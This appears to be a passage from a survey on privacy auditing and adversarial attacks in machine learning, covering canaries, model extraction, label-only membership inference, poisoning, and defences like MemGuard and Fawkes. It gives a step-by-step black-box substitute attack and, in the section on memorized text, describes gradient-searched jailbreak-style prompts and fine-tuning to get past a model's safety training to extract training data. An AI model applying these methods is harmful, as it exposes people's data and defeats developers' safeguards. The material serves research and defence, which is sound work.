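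The cause is $\delta$, because the theorem has to hold for every $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-private algorithm, including one that normally behaves well but occasionally reveals information about many canaries at once. To allow for that possibility, the calculation in effect multiplies $\delta$ by a factor in the hundreds or thousands. Real training is unlikely to fail this way, but there is no obvious general way to rule it out.

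### Canaries optimized through the training process

Most one-run audits had used random images or mislabelled ones as canaries. Boglioni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent*, used gradient descent to design better ones. A good canary should have a low loss if the model trained on it and a high loss otherwise. They therefore minimize

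$$\phi = \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{included}} L(w, z_i) \;-\; \sum_{i\,\in\,\text{excluded}} L(w, z_i)$$

where $z_i$ is a canary and $w$ the weights of the finished model.

The weights depend on the canaries, so the auditor needs to know how changing one pixel before training would change the loss after training. This derivative is called a *metagradient*. For a single training step, $w_1 = w_0 - \eta\nabla_w L(w_0, z)$, the pixel's effect through the weights is

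$$-\eta\;\nabla^2_{z,w}L(w_0,z)\;\nabla_w\phi(w_1)$$

Changing the pixel changes the canary's gradient, which changes the weights, which change the final loss. The pixel also affects the final loss directly, which adds a simpler term. When training takes thousands of steps, the computer applies the same chain rule backwards through the whole run. Nasr and colleagues had already done this one step at a time in their attack with a changing canary.

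Differentiating through a long training run normally takes too much memory, so Boglioni and colleagues used REPLAY, a more efficient method that Engstrom and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2025. Engstrom and colleagues had used REPLAY for poisoning, by computing how the pixels of training images affect a model's test loss and then changing those pixels to reduce the model's accuracy. They also used it to choose training settings and to decide how much weight each training example should get. Adapting the poisoning method to auditing required changing only the objective, because both use the metagradient with respect to training pixels.

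Each round of the optimization splits the canaries randomly into included and excluded halves, trains a small network without privacy protection, and adjusts the canaries' pixels. After 500 rounds, the canaries look like random shapes and patterns. Producing 1,000 of them took 96 to 120 hours on one GPU, but auditors can reuse them for other networks and values of $\varepsilon$.

The table shows average lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for CIFAR-10 models with a proved $\varepsilon$ of 8. The auditor saw only the final model and used a later one-run procedure by Mahloujifar, Melis and Chaudhuri. This procedure trains the model on one canary from each pair, and the auditor guesses which one was used.

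| Canaries | Private training from scratch | Private fine-tuning of a pretrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Random images | 0.405 | 0.687 |
| Mislabelled images | 0.225 | 0.632 |
| ClipBKD | 0.270 | 0.841 |
| Metagradient | 0.732 | 1.207 |
| Gradient Max | 0.970 | 1.793 |

Metagradient canaries nearly doubled the bound obtained with random images, and the improvement was much larger on some other datasets. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the advantage mostly disappeared. For training from scratch on CIFAR-10, metagradient canaries gave a bound of 0.000, compared with 0.030 for random images.

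Very small bounds are hard to interpret because Boglioni and colleagues tried up to 100 different numbers of guesses and reported the highest result. Steinke and colleagues did something similar and acknowledge that it lowers the confidence below the stated level. In Boglioni and colleagues' tests on MNIST's handwritten digits, random images gave bounds of about 0.2 for every proved $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 8. A real measurement of leakage should rise with $\varepsilon$, so much of that 0.2 probably comes from reporting the highest result.

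ClipBKD was designed to produce one canary, and it doesn't extend well to 1,000. Only one direction can have the least variation, so every further canary has to use a worse one. MNIST images have 784 pixels, so they don't have 1,000 separate directions. On CIFAR-10, ClipBKD did worse than random images when training started from scratch, though it did better in fine-tuning. The comparison may also be unfair to ClipBKD, because Boglioni and colleagues write that they used the "top" components of the data, which normally means the directions of greatest variation, while Jagielski and colleagues used the direction of least variation.

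Gradient Max is a simpler method that a reviewer of the paper suggested. It changes images to make their gradients as large as possible on a stand-in model, without differentiating through training. It beat the metagradient canaries on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 8$ but did worse on MNIST and on clothing images, so the extra computation for metagradients isn't always worthwhile.

### Interference between canaries

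Canaries in the same training run can affect each other's scores, because including one changes the model used to score the others. *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks* (Even, Berenfeld and colleagues, 2026) compares auditing to a medical trial in which including a record is the treatment and its score is the outcome. Training a separate model for each record corresponds to an ordinary randomized trial. A one-run audit is more like a vaccine trial in which vaccinating some people also protects others.

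Interference between canaries makes correct guesses harder, but it doesn't invalidate the lower bound from Steinke and colleagues' theorem, which makes no assumption about how the canaries affect the model. Estimates of the attack's average success are more vulnerable to interference. To justify them, Even and colleagues need the additional assumption that no single record affects the trained model very much.

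*Detectability without Interference* (Dagréou, Dorseuil and colleagues, 2026) introduces IBIS, a method for designing canaries to avoid the problem. IBIS starts with influence functions, a tool from robust statistics that estimates, without retraining, how removing one record would change a model. It uses them to select training images that strongly affect their own scores but not each other's. It then optimizes the images' pixels, with a penalty when the network represents two canaries similarly.

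On CIFAR-10, at a false positive rate of 5%, IBIS canaries reached a true positive rate of 31%, compared with 22% for mislabelled images and 15% for metagradient canaries. IBIS canaries took 1.2 hours to produce, and metagradient canaries took 96 to 120. Metagradient canaries had outperformed mislabelled images in Boglioni and colleagues' experiments, so the ranking seems to depend on the details of training. When Dagréou and colleagues computed lower bounds on $\varepsilon$ for private training, IBIS and metagradient canaries did about equally well. One-run audits remain weaker than audits with many runs, and it is an open question whether better canaries can close the gap.

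Auditors of language models also have to consider how canaries affect the model. *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing* (2026) recommends planting them in the training run that produces the final model, so that the audit measures the model people will use. Strings of random words would be easy to recognize but might harm that model. The researchers therefore had a version of the same model write the canaries when they audited a 12-billion-parameter model being fine-tuned on company emails. They prompted it for unique text that resembled the real emails, and varied how random its word choices were. Canaries that look like user data also make the result easier to interpret, because they show what kind of text the model could leak.

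## Experiments that use one field's attacks in the other

An auditor who owns a model can plant canaries and retrain the model as often as the budget allows. Outside attackers have less access, and many can only query a finished model. Several of their best methods come from adversarial robustness research. When such an attack works in a laboratory, it shows that someone with the researchers' access and knowledge could carry it out on the kind of model they tested, but not that real attackers have that access.

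### Copying a model in order to fool it

The eyeglass attack needs the classifier's weights because it uses the gradient to decide how to change each pixel. An attacker who sees only the outputs can train a copy of the classifier and attack the copy instead. This works because an image that fools one network often fools others trained for the same task, a property called *transfer*.

Copying a model through its outputs is model extraction, which threatens trade secrets and private training data. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, showed how little it can take. In logistic regression with two labels, the confidence $p$ for an input $x$ depends on a list of weights $w$ and a constant $\beta$:

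$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+\beta)}} \qquad\text{so}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x+\beta$$

Every query therefore gives the attacker one linear equation. If the input has $d$ features, $d+1$ random queries are normally enough to solve for all the unknowns. With 650 queries, Tramèr and colleagues copied a digit classifier on Amazon's service in 70 seconds, and the copy agreed with the original on every input they tested. Hiding the confidence scores slowed extraction but didn't prevent it. Their label-only attacks used up to 100 times as many queries and produced copies that agreed with the original on more than 99% of inputs.

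They described extraction as a possible "stepping stone to evasion". But Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, had posted an attack of this kind seven months earlier, so the two lines of work developed more or less in parallel. Papernot and colleagues didn't need an accurate copy. They needed a *substitute* with a similar *decision boundary*, the border between inputs that get different labels. Their attack works as follows:

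1. Collect about 100 inputs of the right kind, such as handwritten digits.
2. Choose a network design that suits the task.
3. Ask the target model to label each input.
4. Train the substitute on those labels.
5. For each input $x$ with label $y$, create a new input $x+\lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x F_y(x))$, where $F_y$ is the substitute's confidence in $y$ and $\lambda$ is a small step. This explores the directions in which the substitute's answer changes fastest.
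6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 a few times. Then build adversarial examples on the substitute and submit them to the target.

Each round doubles the number of inputs, so 100 images become 6,400 after six rounds. Papernot and colleagues also tried querying the target with random noise, but the substitutes learned nothing useful from it.

A digit classifier hosted by the company MetaMind mislabelled 84.24% of the altered digits. When the researchers started from 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad, the rate was still 78.72%. The substitute models were only 81% and 67% accurate, compared with 95% for the target. With only 800 queries, the attack succeeded 96.19% and 88.94% of the time against models hosted by Amazon and Google, respectively. At Google's minimum price of $0.50 per 1,000 predictions, those queries would have cost 40 cents.

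These rates are now mainly of historical interest. The researchers had trained the target models in their own accounts, on an easy task and without any defence. They also made large changes to the images, altering each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about 77 of 255 brightness levels, though people could still read the digits.

Papernot and colleagues use the term *gradient masking* for defences that only hide the gradient. In one test, they trained a digit classifier on adversarial examples with changes of up to 0.15, then attacked it with changes of 0.3. A single-step attack succeeded 10% of the time using the classifier's own gradient, but 39% of the time using a substitute model's gradient. The defence had made the classifier's gradient misleading without moving the decision boundary far enough. Training against changes of 0.3 reduced the substitute attack's success rate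 to 1.3%. According to *Stochastic Substitute Training* (2018), many researchers then used the substitute attack to test their own defences.

It is less clear how much the attacker needs to know about the target's design. Papernot and colleagues concluded that the choice of substitute has a limited effect. But in one of their comparisons, transfer rates ranged from 43% to 76%, and the substitute with the target's architecture did best. A review by Duddu, He and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, lists similar architecture, similar behaviour and similar training data among the things that help attacks transfer.

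### Membership from the distance to the boundary

Privacy researchers have used adversarial examples to build membership inference attacks that work without confidence scores. In July 2020, *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues) and *Membership Leakage in Label-Only Exposures* (Li and Zhang) both proposed measuring how far a photograph is from its nearest adversarial example, and guessing that it was in the training set if the distance is large.

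Training explains why this works. The training algorithm keeps adjusting the weights until the right name gets a high confidence on the training photographs, which tends to push the decision boundary away from them. It does nothing of the kind for photographs it never sees. In logistic regression, the distance to the boundary even determines the confidence exactly:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{1}{\|w\|}\,\left|\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right|$$

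If the weight vector has length 2, a photograph classified with 99% confidence lies 2.3 from the boundary, and one classified with 90% confidence lies 1.1 from it. An attacker who can measure the distance therefore gets the same ranking of photographs as one who sees the confidence scores. Deep networks have curved boundaries, so the relationship is only approximate for them, but Li and Zhang found that members lie further from the boundary on average.

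An attacker who sees only the model's labels can estimate the photograph's distance from the decision boundary with HopSkipJump, an adversarial attack from robustness research. The attack starts from any image with a different label and moves towards the photograph until it reaches the boundary. It then queries slightly altered images to estimate which way the boundary runs, moves to a closer point on it, and repeats. The final distance is an estimate of how much the photograph can be altered before the model changes its label.

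Li and Zhang also tested a method closer to the substitute attack. It trains a local model on the target's labels and uses the local model's confidence scores to infer membership. *OSLO* (2024) traces this idea to the transferability of adversarial examples.

Label-only attacks defeat defences that round, perturb or hide a model's confidence scores while leaving its labels unchanged, because the attacks don't use these scores. Choquette-Choo and colleagues call this kind of defence, which includes MemGuard, *confidence masking*. Gradient masking has the same flaw, since it also hides the signal that known attacks use but leaves the decision boundary where it was. Li and Zhang found that heavy *regularization*, which discourages a model from fitting its training data too closely, did reduce the leakage. Differential privacy also limits label-only attacks, because its bound applies to anything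 an attacker can compute from the trained model.

The main weakness of the distance signal is that some photographs are easier to classify than others. A sharp, well-lit portrait of Alice may lie far from the boundary even if the classifier never trained on it, while a blurred training photograph may lie close. *Membership inference attack with relative decision boundary distance* (2023) reports that most earlier label-only attacks fail to separate members from non-members for this reason, and that the usual tests on equal numbers of each had overstated their performance. It proposes using a relative distance instead. *OSLO* reports that label-only attacks also typically need many queries and rarely identify many members at low false positive rates. LiRA's shadow models account for how hard each photograph is to classify, but an attacker who has only the target model and the labels it outputs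 may not have the data to train them.

Xue, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Leaks by Adversaries*, replaced the distance with the number of steps an adversarial attack needs to succeed. If Alice's photograph takes more steps than a chosen threshold, the attacker guesses she is a member. The method works with several levels of access, because the attacker can count the steps of a gradient-based attack, an attack that uses confidence scores, or HopSkipJump.

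When the attacker saw only labels, counting steps was more accurate than measuring distance in nine of twelve comparisons. The average gain across all twelve was only 0.6 percentage points, and the largest was about 2 points. The advantage was sometimes larger when the attacker had the weights. For one network trained on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, counting steps was 90.5% accurate, compared with 85.7% for an attack based on the loss and 82.8% for measuring distance.

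The method takes an attacker with the weights about 33 milliseconds per photograph and one with only labels about 4 seconds, whereas training a single shadow model took half an hour. However, Xue and colleagues left out attacks that train extra models, including LiRA, and their tables report average performance on equal numbers of members and non-members, so their results don't establish whether counting steps avoids the problem with easy photographs. They also write at one point that members lie closer to the boundary, which contradicts the earlier work. This is probably a slip, because their own tests of the distance attack treat a larger distance as a sign of membership and do better than chance.

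### Prompts that bring out memorized text

Robustness researchers who study language models look for *jailbreaks*, prompts that make a model produce something its developers trained it to refuse. One way to find them is an automated search that repeatedly replaces parts of a prompt, guided by the model's gradients, and keeps the replacements that make the desired output more likely. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish. Researchers can use the same search to look for a prompt that makes the model reproduce a particular passage from its training data.

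Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, turned this into a measure of memorization. Let $|y|$ be the length of a passage in tokens, the words and word fragments that a language model processes, and let $x^*$ be the shortest prompt that makes the model output exactly that passage. The *adversarial compression ratio* is

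$$\mathrm{ACR}(y) = \frac{|y|}{|x^*|}$$

Schwarzschild and colleagues divide the length of a passage by the length of the prompt that produces it, so a 4-token prompt that produces a 20-token quotation gives a ratio of 5. They count a passage as memorized if the ratio is above 1, because the prompt is then too short to spell out the passage, and the rest must come from the model. The search for a prompt tries a shorter one after each success and a longer one after each failure.

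This definition avoids problems with two older ones. The first counts a passage as memorized if the model can complete it from its opening words, which misses memorized passages that the model has been trained not to output. The second counts a passage as memorized if any prompt produces it, even "repeat after me" followed by the passage itself.

A measure like this could give false alarms if a well-chosen prompt could make a model output any text. To test this, Schwarzschild and colleagues tried 100 strings of random tokens and never found a prompt shorter than the string itself. This result was almost certain, because a model that always picks the most likely next token gives only one output per prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000 times as many 10-token strings as 9-token prompts, so only about one random 10-token string in 50,000 could have a shorter prompt.

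A more informative check used sentences from news articles published after the models' training, because a good language model might be able to compress ordinary English it had never seen. None of these sentences had a ratio above 1 either. By contrast, a model with 1.4 billion parameters had memorized almost half of a set of famous quotations, and larger models had memorized more.

The measure is most useful for testing *unlearning*, which tries to make a model forget certain data without retraining it from scratch. Schwarzschild and colleagues trained a model on 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors, then used a standard method to make it forget 5% of them. After 16 steps of unlearning, the model could no longer complete any of those answers exactly, but short prompts could still make it produce a considerable share of them. In another test, a chatbot was given a hidden instruction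 not to provide famous quotations. It refused an ordinary request, but an optimized prompt of nearly the same length as before still produced the quotation. As with confidence masking, the defence changed what ordinary users see without removing the information.

The usual form of the search needs the model's weights, though a version without gradients gave similar results. The search also needs the passage in advance, so it can confirm that a model memorized a known text but can't discover memorized texts that aren't already known. Because the search may miss the shortest prompt, the measured ratio is a lower bound, much like the $\varepsilon$ from a privacy audit, and a ratio below 1 doesn't prove that the model has forgotten the passage.

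Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, used the same kind of search without a target passage. They started from a known trick that had extracted training data from a commercial chatbot, which was to ask it to repeat one word forever. On an open model, they noticed that when this trick did produce memorized text, the model had first gone through a stretch of high uncertainty about the next token. The standard measure of that uncertainty is the entropy

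$$H_t = -\sum_u p_{t,u}\,\ln p_{t,u}$$

where $p_{t,u}$ is the probability that the model gives to token $u$ at position $t$. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token, and highest when all tokens are equally likely. Ko and colleagues searched for short prompts that keep the average entropy high, and called them *confusion-inducing*.

For each method, they generated 500 outputs and counted how many contained at least 50 consecutive tokens from public collections of training text:

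| Model | Repeated-word prompts | Random tokens | Confusion-inducing prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 (65 billion parameters) | 0.0% | 7.4% | 16.0% |
| Llama 2 (70 billion) | 0.2% | 10.8% | 22.2% |
| OLMo (7 billion) | 0.0% | 1.2% | 6.0% |

The optimized prompts did at least twice as well as random tokens on every model. But random tokens, which need no optimization or access to the weights, did far better than the repeated-word trick. The percentages are shares of outputs, so they don't measure how much of the training data an attacker could recover. The attacker also can't choose which text the model produces, and much of the text in these outputs was widely published, such as a psalm or descriptions of software.

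The models in the table are base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions or refuse requests. For three models with such training, Ko and colleagues first had to weaken the training by fine-tuning, and then extracted exact passages in 2.8% to 6.0% of outputs. The paper's introduction gives higher rates of 18.8% and 10.6% for two of these models, but those include passages with up to ten of the 50 tokens wrong.

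Fine-tuning seems to have mattered more than the optimized prompts here. On the chat version of Llama 2, confusion-inducing prompts succeeded 1.2% of the time without fine-tuning, the same as random tokens. After fine-tuning, the confusion-inducing prompts succeeded 3.0% of the time and random tokens 2.4%, a difference of three outputs in 500. An attacker would need the weights to run the optimization, and permission to fine-tune the model to get past its safety training. Anyone who downloads an open model has both, but an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot does not.

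### Poisoning that exposes other people's data

Some attackers combine attacks from both fields. In *Truth Serum* (2022), Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues poisoned a training set to make the model reveal more about other people's records.

An attacker who has a photograph of Alice can use data poisoning to test whether a company trained on it. The attacker contributes several copies of the photograph to the training data, labelled "Bob". If the training set doesn't also contain a correctly labelled copy, the classifier learns to predict "Bob" with high confidence. If it does, the conflicting label makes the classifier's confidence noticeably lower. Poisoning makes membership inference much easier because it turns an ordinary photograph into an exception that the model has to memorize.

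On CIFAR-10, eight planted copies, about 0.03% of the training data, raised the true positive rate of membership inference from 7% to 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1%. An attacker who controlled half of the data could make membership inference about eight times as precise for everyone else's records, without choosing a target in advance.

The attacker needs a way to add records, which is realistic when a company collects data from the public or several organizations train a model together. Cryptography can keep those organizations from seeing each other's data, but it doesn't stop one of them from contributing poisoned records. Differential privacy limits the attack, because its guarantee holds even if the attacker controls every other record. By the formula from the audits, the attack can reach a true positive rate of 59% at a false positive rate of 0.1% only if $\varepsilon$ is at least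 6.4, ignoring $\delta$.

### When attackers work together

Different people can carry out the poisoning and the membership inference attack. Duddu and colleagues (USENIX Security 2026) studied *collusion*, in which one attacker's results help another. For instance, someone searching for an adversarial example may send a model thousands of queries and discard the answers, which another attacker could use to train a substitute model.

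Their framework predicts that collusion between two attacks will work if the first increases a factor that the second benefits from. Poisoning can add unusual records, or make a model treat members and non-members more differently. Attacks on a finished model can supply knowledge, such as a working copy of the model or some of its training data.

Duddu and colleagues tested five combinations that they had not found in earlier work. Two of them involve *distribution inference*, which guesses a property of the whole training set, such as its share of men. Another involves *attribute inference*, which guesses a sensitive fact about one person. The table gives one result for each combination:

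| First attack | Second attack | Measure for the second attack | Alone | With the first attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor poisoning | Model extraction | Agreement between copy and target | 89.6% | 84.4% |
| Model extraction | Distribution inference | Accuracy in telling 45% men from 55% | 70.0% | 99.0% |
| Data reconstruction | Membership inference | TPR at 1% FPR | 1.5% | 3.5% |
| Data reconstruction | Attribute inference | Area under the curve (50% is guessing) | 69.3% | 74.0% |
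| Data reconstruction | Distribution inference | Accuracy in telling 50% from 90% of one sex | 63.4% | 87.7% |

Poisoning didn't help extraction, as expected from the framework. The copies became less accurate and matched the target's predictions less often. But the target's own accuracy also fell, from 87% to 78% on CIFAR-10 and from 62% to 34% on CIFAR-100, so the attackers were copying a damaged model. The paper gives the amount of poison as 0.05% to 0.2% in its text but 5% to 20% in its results, and the large losses of accuracy fit the higher figures better.

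Extraction helped distribution inference the most. It raised accuracy from 70% to 98% even when the copies had a different architecture from the target's, although the baseline had a standard deviation of about 15 points between runs.

The benefit for membership inference was much less convincing. The attacker reached the 3.5% in the table by replacing half of its own data with reconstructed records. When it replaced three quarters, the rate fell back to 2.1%, probably because errors in the reconstructions built up. On a second dataset, the rate rose at best from 2.5% to 2.8%, or about three more of the 1,000 member images in the test.

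All three experiments with reconstructed data assume an attacker with white-box access, such as a participant in federated learning who sees the model's gradients. Some of the target models were also very small. The attribute inference model was trained on only 1,000 photographs, and small training sets usually increase memorization. A stronger second attacker may not need a partner, since someone who already has the weights, for instance, gains nothing from another person's copy of the model.

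*Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines* (2026), a summary from Duddu and colleagues' research group, Aalto SSG, says that their guideline "accurately predicts new" cases of collusion. All five predictions were right in at least some settings. However, the guideline predicts success for 36 of the 37 pairs of attacks that the paper considers, so four successes are weak evidence that it can tell combinations that work from those that don't. The papers it explains are also a biased sample, because Duddu and colleagues searched for work in which one attack increases another. Four of their five new tests combine two attacks that both extract information. Only the fifth, poisoning followed by extraction, combines an attack on a model's behaviour with an attack on its secrets, and that pair failed, as predicted.

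## Experiments that apply one field's defences to the other's problem

A membership inference attack usually relies on a classifier that sorts records into members and non-members. To defend against it, privacy researchers have borrowed methods from robustness research for training a model against an opponent and for fooling a classifier. Researchers have also used smoothing certificates to protect privacy, and privacy noise to resist poisoning and malicious instructions. Only some of these borrowed techniques have a proof that holds for the new problem.

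### Training against a membership attacker

Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr (2018), in *Machine Learning with Membership Privacy using Adversarial Regularization*, kept the structure of adversarial training and changed the opponent. In adversarial training, the inner search looks for the worst change to a photograph. In *adversarial regularization*, it looks for the best membership attacker $h$, a neural network that sees a record, its label and the model's confidence scores, and outputs the probability that the record is a member:

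$$\min_f \Big( L_D(f) + \lambda \max_h G_f(h) \Big)$$

$L_D(f)$ is the model's ordinary loss on its training set, and $\lambda$ sets how much privacy counts. The attacker's gain is

$$G_f(h) = \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{members}}[\ln h] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{non-members}}[\ln(1-h)]$$

If the model behaves identically on members and non-members, the best attacker always outputs 0.5, and the gain falls to its minimum of $\ln 0.5$, or about $-0.69$. Training alternates between several updates to the attacker and one to the model. The attacker trains on a mixture of the model's training records and reference records that the model never trains on. The model's update reduces both its own loss and the attacker's success.

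This defence reduced the attack's accuracy from 67.6% to 51.6% on shopping records and from 63% to 51% on hospital records. Random guessing would be 50% accurate. The model's own accuracy fell by about four percentage points in both cases. Nasr and colleagues argued that the defence guaranteed membership privacy because the model had already been trained against the strongest attacker. The guarantee holds only if the inner search finds the strongest attacker, and nothing ensures that one neural network, updated a few steps at a time, is that attacker.

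In *Systematic Evaluation of Privacy Risks of Machine Learning Models*, Song and Mittal (2020) attacked the defended models by checking whether the confidence in the correct label exceeded a threshold set for that label. The best of these attacks were right 59.5% of the time on the shopping records and 58.6% on the hospital records.

An even cruder attack answers "member" whenever the model classifies a record correctly. With equal numbers of members and non-members, its accuracy is

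$$\frac12 + \frac{\text{training accuracy} - \text{test accuracy}}{2}$$

The defended shopping model classified 92.7% of its training records and 76.6% of new ones correctly, so this attack is right 58% of the time. The reported attack accuracy of 51.6% therefore came from a weak attack.

Song and Mittal also compared the defence with *early stopping*, which ends ordinary training sooner. The same attacks succeeded 59.2% of the time against an undefended shopping model stopped at 76.4% accuracy, about as often as against the defended one. The min-max game seems to have protected members mainly by making the model fit its training data less closely, which can be done with less computation.

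### Misleading the attacker's classifier

Jia, Salem and colleagues (2019), in *MemGuard*, left the model alone and changed its answers. If the attacker uses a classifier, the defender can turn each list of confidence scores into an adversarial example against it:

1. Train a membership classifier of the defender's own, since the attacker's is unknown.
2. For each query, search for noise that moves this classifier's output to about 0.5. The noisy scores must still add up to 1, and the top label must stay the same.
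3. Add the noise with a probability chosen to keep the average distortion within a budget. If the noise changes the scores by a total of 0.8 and the budget is 0.4, add it half the time.
4. Give the same answer whenever someone repeats a query. Otherwise, an attacker could collect both versions and work out which one is real.

The method relies on transfer, meaning that noise that fools the defender's classifier should also fool the attacker's. On records of places people had visited, a distortion budget of about 0.8 (out of a maximum of 2) reduced every tested attack to guessing, including one that had been right 81.1% of the time. Jia and colleagues also tested two attackers who adapted to the defence, one by rounding the scores and the other by adversarial training, and neither succeeded.

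But neither attacker knew exactly how the defender generated the noise. Song and Mittal argue that a proper test should let the attacker apply MemGuard to the shadow models and learn from their defended outputs. Their simple attacks reached 69.1% on the location records and 74.2% on the hospital records. MemGuard helped a little, since the best attacks on the undefended models reached 81.1% and 79.4%.

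The 74.2% came from the crude attack that only checks whether the label is right. MemGuard can't affect this attack because it never changes a label. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* shows the same weakness with an attack that adds random noise to a record and counts how often the label stays the same. On the hospital records, MemGuard held an attack on the confidence scores to 50.0% accuracy, while the label-only attack was right 80.3% of the time with or without the defence. The label-only attack reached 87.4% on shopping records and 89.2% on location records.

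MemGuard's formal guarantee covered only usefulness to customers, by keeping labels unchanged and limiting distortion. Because the labels were unchanged, they could still leak information about the training data.

Using adversarial examples as a defence has a more general problem. An attacker normally crafts them against a classifier that is already fixed. MemGuard's defender has to add the noise before the attacker chooses a classifier, so the attacker can choose one that the noise doesn't fool.

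### Cloaking photographs

People who post photographs online face the same problem, and they also can't change a photograph after someone has copied it. *Fawkes* (Shan, Wenger and colleagues, 2020) introduced a tool that uses data poisoning to protect privacy by *cloaking* photographs before their owner uploads them. If a company collects Alice's cloaked photographs and trains a face recognizer on them, the recognizer should learn the wrong features for her and fail to recognize her in an ordinary photograph from a security camera.

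Face recognizers use a *feature extractor* $\Phi$, a network that turns a photograph into a list of numbers, and they match photographs with similar lists. Fawkes picks a photograph $x_T$ of someone who looks very different from Alice and searches for a small change $\delta$ to Alice's photograph $x$ that solves

$$\min_\delta\ \mathrm{Dist}\big(\Phi(x_T),\,\Phi(x+\delta)\big) \quad\text{subject to}\quad |\delta| < \rho$$

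The result still looks like Alice to a human viewer, but the extractor extracts features similar to the other person's. Shan and colleagues reported protection rates above 95%, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. People had downloaded Fawkes 500,000 times by April 2021.

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition*, object that a cloak has to fool every recognizer anyone will ever train on the photograph, while the company needs only one that works. They tested Fawkes and a similar tool, LowKey, on photographs of 530 celebrities. An ordinary recognizer misidentified cloaked users 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

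The company can respond by running the public cloaking tool on photographs of other people and training an extractor to produce similar features for the cloaked and original versions. After this training, cloaked users were no harder to recognize than anyone else. This is easier than ordinary adversarial training because the cloaks are fixed and can't adapt to the new model. A detector trained the same way found cloaked photographs with 99.8% precision and recall, so cloaking could draw attention to people who want to avoid it.

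The company can also wait for newer models. The April 2021 update of Fawkes always fooled the extractor it targeted, but failed against MagFace, a newer one. LowKey fooled MagFace, but not a recognizer that the researchers built from OpenAI's CLIP model.

These results are slightly weaker evidence about the future than they seem, because they show that the cloaks failed to transfer to some models that already existed. MagFace came out a month before the Fawkes update, and CLIP came out in the same month as LowKey. A separate ImageNet test supports the claim about time more directly. Adversarial examples made against an ensemble of models from around 2015 fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on much later ones.

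Updating the tool doesn't restore protection either. When half of a user's photographs had the old Fawkes cloak and half had the new one, the extractor that the new cloak was designed to fool had an error rate of only 6%. A single uncloaked photograph could also undo most of the protection, and most people already have uncloaked photographs online. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues conclude that people need legislation rather than better cloaks.

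Recent tests of Fawkes are unfavourable too. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025), which proposes a rival method, reports that JPEG compression and random noise weaken Fawkes, and that it has little effect on commercial services from Amazon and Face++. The test compares a person's identity before and after protection instead of training a recognizer on cloaked photographs, so the results don't directly contradict the 100% figure from 2020.

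Newer tools are designed to fix particular weaknesses. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) presents FaceCloak, whose cloaks keep working after common image transformations. One of its components raised average protection against six recognition models from 76.6% to 85.8%. *Asymmetric Invertible Threat* (2026) trains cloaks against a simulated opponent that tries to remove them. This makes known removal methods less effective, but the cloak is still fixed before the real opponent chooses a method.

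The tests may also overstate how well cloaks work. Real systems detect and align a face before comparing it, then apply a threshold to decide whether two photographs match. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (2026) argues that evaluations often get both parts wrong. LowKey's designers optimized their cloaks through the detection and alignment step and searched for matches among other photographs of the same person, but later researchers dropped both practices.

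Artists use similar tools to stop image generators from imitating their work. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) tested three of them and found that they did not protect artists reliably. In *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), a system called LightShed estimates and subtracts the changes that two such tools, Glaze and Nightshade, made to an image.

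### Robust Privacy

PixelDP used privacy noise to prove robustness. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Privacy*, go the other way. Suppose a classifier provably gives the same label to every input within distance $R$ of $x$. Someone who sees only the label then can't tell which of those inputs produced it. By their definition, $x$ has $(R,\alpha)$-Robust Privacy if, with probability at least $1-\alpha$,

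$$f(x') = f(x) \quad\text{for every } x' \text{ with } \|x'-x\| < R$$

Randomized smoothing provides such a radius, and $\alpha$ is the chance that its certificate is wrong. To prove the privacy bound, let an attacker choose any $x'$ within the radius and receive the label of either $x$ or $x'$, picked by a fair coin. With probability at least $1-\alpha$ the labels are identical, and the attacker can only guess. Otherwise, the attacker might always be right. The probability of a correct answer is therefore at most

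$$\frac{1-\alpha}{2} + \alpha = \frac12 + \frac{\alpha}{2}$$

With $\alpha = 0.01$, that is 50.5%.

This guarantee covers less than differential privacy, which protects every pair of neighbouring datasets. Any classifier that predicts more than one class has a decision boundary, and inputs near that boundary get little or no protection.

Jin and colleagues first tested whether a predicted label reveals someone's age. A model used insurance records to predict whether a patient was high-risk, and the attacker knew everything about the patient except age. Without protection, the median range of ages compatible with a "high-risk" label was 23.5 years. The highest noise level widened this range to 30.0 years but reduced the model's accuracy from 100% to 84.2%. At the lowest noise level, the certified radius was about 5 (apparently in years). The compatible range was 23.4 years, no wider than without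 protection, so the certificate only described uncertainty that existed without the noise.

The more striking result concerns model inversion. The attack sees only labels, and it finds its way towards a recognizable face by making small changes to an image and watching when the label changes. Smoothing removes many of these changes. The target was a classifier for 1,000 celebrities:

| Defence | Accuracy | Inversion success |
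|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.03$ | 100% | 44% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.05$ | 98.4% | 21% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.06$ | 95.0% | 17% |
| Smoothing, $\sigma = 0.08$ | 81.6% | 8% |
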